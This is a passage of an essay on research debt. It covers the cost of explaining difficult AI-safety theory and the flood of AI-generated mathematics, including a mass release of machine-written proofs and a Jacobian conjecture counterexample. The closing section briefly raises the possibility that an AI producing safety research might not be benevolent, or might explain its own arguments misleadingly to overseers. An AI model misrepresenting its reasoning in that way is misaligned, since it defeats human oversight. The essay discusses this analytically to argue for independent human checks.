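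The other feature is the *redlink*, a link to a page that nobody has written yet. Readers who see one know that the explanation is missing, not that they failed to find it. Redlinks together are in effect a public list of suspected exposition gaps. LessWrong kept redlinks for new pages, but it kept Arbital's prerequisites and reading paths only on the imported pages, so new writers can't use those to guide readers with different backgrounds.

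Other projects divide the work differently. AISafety.info, which Rob Miles founded, publishes answers to common questions about AI safety and has recruited writers through events such as the hackathon announced in *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)*. Short answers are easier for volunteers to write and for editors to correct than a full explanation of a theory. The AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook from the French AI safety nonprofit CeSIA, covers the whole field in a planned order, as does Dan Hendrycks's printed textbook. Textbooks are worth the effort by Olah and Carter's arithmetic, because nearly every newcomer needs the basics. But they can't give much space to something like infra-Bayesianism, which has far fewer readers and takes far longer to explain.

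That leaves the specialised theories most dependent on funders. Wentworth had suggested that distillers apply to the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund. The FTX Future Fund collapsed seven months later, along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, and the Center for AI Safety had to find other funding for its bounties. CORAL has done better at raising money. Kosoy reported in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that it spent about $400,000 in a year, with money from MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and two other sources. On the same page, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher but raised nothing.

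A group with two researchers would give up a lot by spending a salary on explanation, which may be why MIRI's commission mattered so much. The introduction it paid for is still in use, and someone linked to it in a discussion of Kosoy's work in April 2026. Funders who want more explanations like this could include money for an adjunct distiller in their grants for difficult theory. The distiller would then have a salary, a subject that someone already considers worth funding, and a researcher who has agreed to answer questions.

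## Whether AI shrinks or enlarges the debt

A distiller needs a salary, while a chatbot can explain a paper at any hour for very little money and try again if the reader is still lost. If the explanations are good, AI could greatly reduce research debt. But AI also produces new results, and people have to understand those too.

Olah and Carter's model can be used to compare these effects. In a group of 50 people, each person spends 10 hours writing up one idea and 4 hours understanding each of the other 49, for a total of 206 hours per person. If AI explanations cut the 4 hours to 2, the total falls to 108 hours. If AI also helps each person produce four results instead of one, the total rises to 4 × 10 + 4 × 49 × 2 = 432 hours, more than twice the total without AI.

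### An explanation for each reader

In an essay for the Topos Institute, Hamidah Oderinwale proposed building "cognitive compilers". Just as a compiler translates code into instructions a machine can run, a cognitive compiler would translate a technical paper into a form that suits its reader. For example, a student needs an explanation at the right level, while someone checking the result needs a formal one.

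Oderinwale's example is Distill, where each article needed a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. The essay suggests making parts of explanations reusable, so an author could embed an existing interactive diagram in a new paper. The essay doesn't discuss chatbots, but they fit the description better than Distill did in one respect, because they can give every reader a different explanation.

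In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes asking language models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, find references and look for mistakes. Idrissi finds them useful but is much less impressed by their writing, which spends paragraphs on elementary details and hides the key point "in a turn of phrase". Tao makes nearly the same complaint and adds that AI-written mathematics often lacks the overview a reader needs to decide whether the argument is worth reading. A reader stuck on the key step may therefore get the least help with it.

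AI can sometimes write well enough to satisfy experts. Tao describes a test by the First Proof project in which four AI systems tried ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Expert referees judged both the mathematics and the writing. For seven of the problems, at least one system's solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

But experts are poor judges of what a newcomer will understand, and even newcomers judge their own understanding poorly. The best evidence would come from testing readers on a new case after they had read a paper with or without a chatbot's help. They would have to take the test without the chatbot, or their scores would partly reflect its ability. Asking readers to predict their scores would also help. If the chatbot raised the predictions more than the scores, it would mostly be giving people false confidence. This is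 a danger because readers can keep asking until an answer feels satisfying, whether or not it is right. Oderinwale doesn't test comprehension in the essay, but does ask people who build explanations to measure it.

### Five stages and a growing queue

Tao's essay, based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, supports the more pessimistic view. It starts with the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible, then adds what that goal leaves out, which results in a pipeline of five stages.

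| Stage | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Generation | A person or an AI finds a proof |
| Verification | Someone, or a computer, checks that it is correct |
| Exposition | Someone explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to follow |
| Acceptance | Other mathematicians digest it and use it in their own work |
| Entry into the standard theory | The field finds the right proof and the natural level of generality, and teaches the result to students |

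AI has greatly sped up generation. It has also sped up verification, with the help of proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Tao expects AI to get better at exposition too. But the last stage, which Tao considers the most valuable, is acceptance by the community. It needs broad agreement that builds up slowly, and authors and their tools can't force it.

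Speeding up only the early stages makes the queue for the later ones longer. Suppose a field produces ten proofs a month and can handle ten at every later stage. If AI raises the output of verified proofs to 50 a month, 40 a month will wait for a readable explanation, or 480 after a year. If AI then learns to write 50 good explanations a month, 40 a month will wait for acceptance instead.

The longer queue can also delay results that people would have understood promptly before. If mathematicians still absorb ten results a month and can't easily tell which of the 50 matter, they may miss most of the important ones. Tao calls this "proof indigestion" and sees early signs of it. A website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated proofs. For many of them, no expert has volunteered to check the argument, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to check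 it themselves.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

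Each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Reading the manuscripts takes far longer, since some run to 170 pages or more. If one expert needed 100 hours to digest the work on each problem, all 372 would take 37,200 hours, or about 23 years of full-time work. Acceptance requires more than one reader, so the total could be several times higher.

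*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' first reactions, which ranged from awe to anger. Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two completely different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Xiaolei Wu saw that the list included almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory. Henry Wilton thought that the quality of the write-ups varied wildly and that checking and digesting the proofs he cared about would take months. He also said that if OpenAI wanted to wreck the community of mathematicians, the release would be an effective way to do it.

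Three weeks before the release, the mathematician Henry Cohn described the problem using the same metaphor as Olah and Carter. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that AI is much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, which are often cryptic, poorly motivated and full of unnecessary calculation. Human work often starts out that way too, but its authors usually try to clean it up. Cohn thinks an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all", and notes that mathematicians get less credit for improving a discovery than for making it.

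*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a smaller-scale example. OpenAI returned proposed solutions to 21 open problems, and the researchers considered ten of them genuine. The material was poorly written, and the researchers had to do substantial work to understand and rewrite it. In Olah and Carter's terms, the interpretive labour had moved from the author to the readers.

### Is a proof nobody understands worth anything?

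The harshest criticism of the October release came from the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying and using it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's papers, which they call "industrial pollution" of mathematics.

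One of their objections is that a computer can check a proof without checking that the statement means what mathematicians intended. In Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had simpler solids in mind, and mathematicians took about a century to define precisely which ones the formula covers. An AI could similarly prove a statement that differs slightly from the question.

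This risk is more serious for some statements than for others. One of the most striking results in the release is a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, about where a function connected with the prime numbers can equal zero. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, so a person can check it fairly easily. Other statements need many new definitions, any of which could be wrong.

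DeMillo and Lipton also distrust the software. They describe bugs found in Lean over the summer that caused it to accept false proofs, including a supposed disproof of a famous conjecture. This is a good reason to check important proofs with more than one program, though they report that an independent checker missed the same errors.

Their most important objection would apply even if every proof were perfect. They argue that a proof is valuable because people can use its ideas elsewhere, so if a graduate student can't get a new way of thinking from a manuscript, its usefulness is "effectively zero".

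*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) provides evidence against this. Xie looked for reusable methods in the release's work on 38 of the 372 problems. An AI read the papers on each problem, usually picked out up to three promising ideas, and compared them with earlier work. One idea came from a proof that a circuit of AND and OR gates only three layers deep needs a very large number of gates to compute a certain function. Xie combined a lemma from that proof with known methods and obtained a bound for every fixed depth of three or more.

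One reused lemma shows that people can learn something from these proofs, but it doesn't show that the whole release is useful, especially as Xie chose the most prominent problems. Idrissi points out that knowing a statement is true can also be enormously valuable before anyone understands why, even though the work isn't finished until someone does.

The Oxford mathematician András Juhász makes a broader defence of using AI in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He argues that if AI could find a cure for cancer in a few weeks, nobody would accept researchers continuing to run experiments by hand because they value the process. Mathematics should likewise serve the public, he says, and a readable AI proof gives everyone new techniques to study. This is a strong argument against banning AI from mathematics, but it is a much weaker argument for releasing obscure proofs than for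 releasing readable ones.

Part of the disagreement is about what the 1979 essay got right. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) concludes that the essay was right that acceptance is a social process but wrong about where that process would lead. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) defends the essay's central point, that a proof becomes trustworthy through its readers, so mechanical checking can succeed without replacing them.

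DeMillo and Lipton are also more open to AI than their tone suggests. They accept that a machine-made proof may contain an insight, as long as people extract it, criticise it and connect it to what they know. Xie tried to do roughly this. As a test, they propose that an AI company choose one important theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone to explain it and answer questions. Tao has a similar rule that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

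Either rule would make the producer do more of the interpretive labour. That would slow publication, but if readers are the bottleneck, it might not slow progress much.

### What digestion added to a correct answer

In July 2026 mathematicians had the chance to digest a single result about the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn several numbers into equally many new ones by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian measures how much it stretches the space near each point. Wherever the Jacobian isn't zero, you can undo the map locally, because nearby points go to different places. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, you can undo the whole map, so no two points, however far apart, end up in the same place.

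On 19 July, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions that Anthropic's model Fable had found. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the formula. The Jacobian is −2 everywhere, yet three different points all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). They are

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

Anyone can check this by substitution. For example, the last of the three outputs is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which at the second point equals 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Checking the formula takes very little time, but the formula does not show why it works. Tao calculated that 1,329 coefficients in the Jacobian could have been non-zero but all cancelled, which made the example look like a "massive miracle".

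Squaring illustrates the explanation. It sends both 3 and −3 to 9, so you can't undo it globally. You can undo it near any number except zero, where the positive and negative square roots merge. If you delete zero, you can undo squaring locally everywhere, but still not globally. This doesn't disprove the conjecture, which is about spaces with no points missing.

The counterexample does something similar with cubic equations, which usually have three roots. The inputs that go to a given output correspond to the roots of a cubic. *Graded Keller maps and the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) shows that these inputs never meet, even when two of the roots merge. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) describes the geometry behind this. You start with a larger space and a three-to-one map, then delete the points where inputs merge, along with another carefully chosen piece.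 Surprisingly, what remains is all of ordinary three-dimensional space, in different coordinates.

That explanation replaced more than a thousand apparent coincidences with one surprising fact. It also made it easier to see what to work on next. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) gives a general recipe whose first case is Fable's example. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts its search from x + x²y + x³z, a natural extension of a simpler expression. This is close to Chow's standard, that readers should feel they could have found the result themselves.

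AI also helped explain the counterexample. Andy Jiang used AI to find the geometric explanation and posted it one day after the counterexample. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) objects that Tao's post also reported ideas that came from an AI. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The novice is bound to win one game or draw both, but hasn't learned to play chess.

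The comparison is a fair warning about explanations that nobody has checked or tried to use. But a messenger couldn't choose which parts to simplify for a different audience, as Tao did when he deliberately used little algebraic geometry and pointed out where something remarkable still happened. The later papers are better evidence that people understood the example, though Weinreich says AI sped up the writing of many of them.

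In this case, AI created an exposition gap and helped to close it within days, while the gap around the disc embedding theorem lasted for decades. But this result was unusually easy to digest. The formula fits on a few lines, anyone can check it, and the conjecture was famous enough to attract many mathematicians at once. Few of the 372 problems in the October release are likely to get that much attention.

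In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that AI might help with longer proofs by searching for shorter versions that replace repeated patterns with definitions and use concepts readers already know. This could reveal a simpler structure, much as the monad replaced three pieces of connecting code with one pattern. But a shorter version isn't always clearer. The definition of genericity, for example, is short but very confusing.

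### What confusion says about a machine-made result

If experts are still confused by an old theorem, it may have an exposition gap worth a distiller's time, but confusion about a proof an AI produced last week is to be expected. This is an inference from how the checks on confusion work. Asking four peers is informative only if they would be less likely to be confused when a good explanation exists and they have had time to find it. With hundreds of new results, peers will be confused by nearly all of them, so a distiller can't use their answers to decide where to start.

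The expert check may also fail. Freedman could still explain his proof after three decades, and Kosoy could supply examples to a distiller, but there may be no one who understands an AI's proof that well. Someone could ask the model, but its explanation might not describe how it found the argument. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI released even a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

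A distiller could instead start with the results that others rely on. Four other papers in the October release cite the result related to the Riemann hypothesis. Another proof shows that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions, and it depends on two more new results from the release. Explaining those results would help readers of several papers. Once a reasonable explanation exists, confusion becomes informative again, because then it matters who is still stuck and at which step.

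Chatbots could also hide confusion that would once have been public, though this too is an inference. Wehrheim's questions about germs exposed an error because they reached the paper's authors. If she had asked a chatbot, it might have invented a plausible definition and the error would have remained. If 100 readers privately ask a chatbot about the same unclear step, each may get a useful answer while the author never learns that the paper needs another paragraph.

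Oderinwale proposes letting readers mark passages that confuse them, whether the cause is the explanation or their own background, but also notes that most papers on alphaXiv, a site built for such comments, have none. A chatbot built into a journal's website could count questions about each passage without readers having to post comments. If 60 of the 100 readers asked about the same line, the author would have much better evidence of confusion than a seminar where nobody asks questions provides. Chatbots therefore hide confusion from authors unless someone collects the questions, with readers' permission, and shares them.

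### When AI does the safety research

The same problems would be harder in AI alignment, where mistakes are often in what people conclude from a result. Lean could have verified a proof of Wentworth's Telephone theorem, because the theorem was correct. But that check couldn't have shown that people were concluding too much from the theorem. Chan, Lang and Jenner found this by trying to explain the theory.

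Another difficulty arises when AI produces the safety research. DeMillo and Lipton warn that using automated systems to police machine-made proofs assumes that "the machines themselves are benevolent". Alignment research is supposed to determine whether that assumption is true. If people can't follow an AI's argument that its successor is safe, asking the same AI for a simpler explanation gives them little independent evidence.

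A safety method could still work without anyone understanding it, and people could test whether it prevents bad behaviour, but tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try. Understanding why a method works helps people predict where it will fail, which is close to what Soares wanted from deconfusion. An AI company could therefore apply Tao's rule to safety results. Before relying on one, it could ask a researcher to explain the argument, including the assumptions the method depends on, to sceptical colleagues without AI help.
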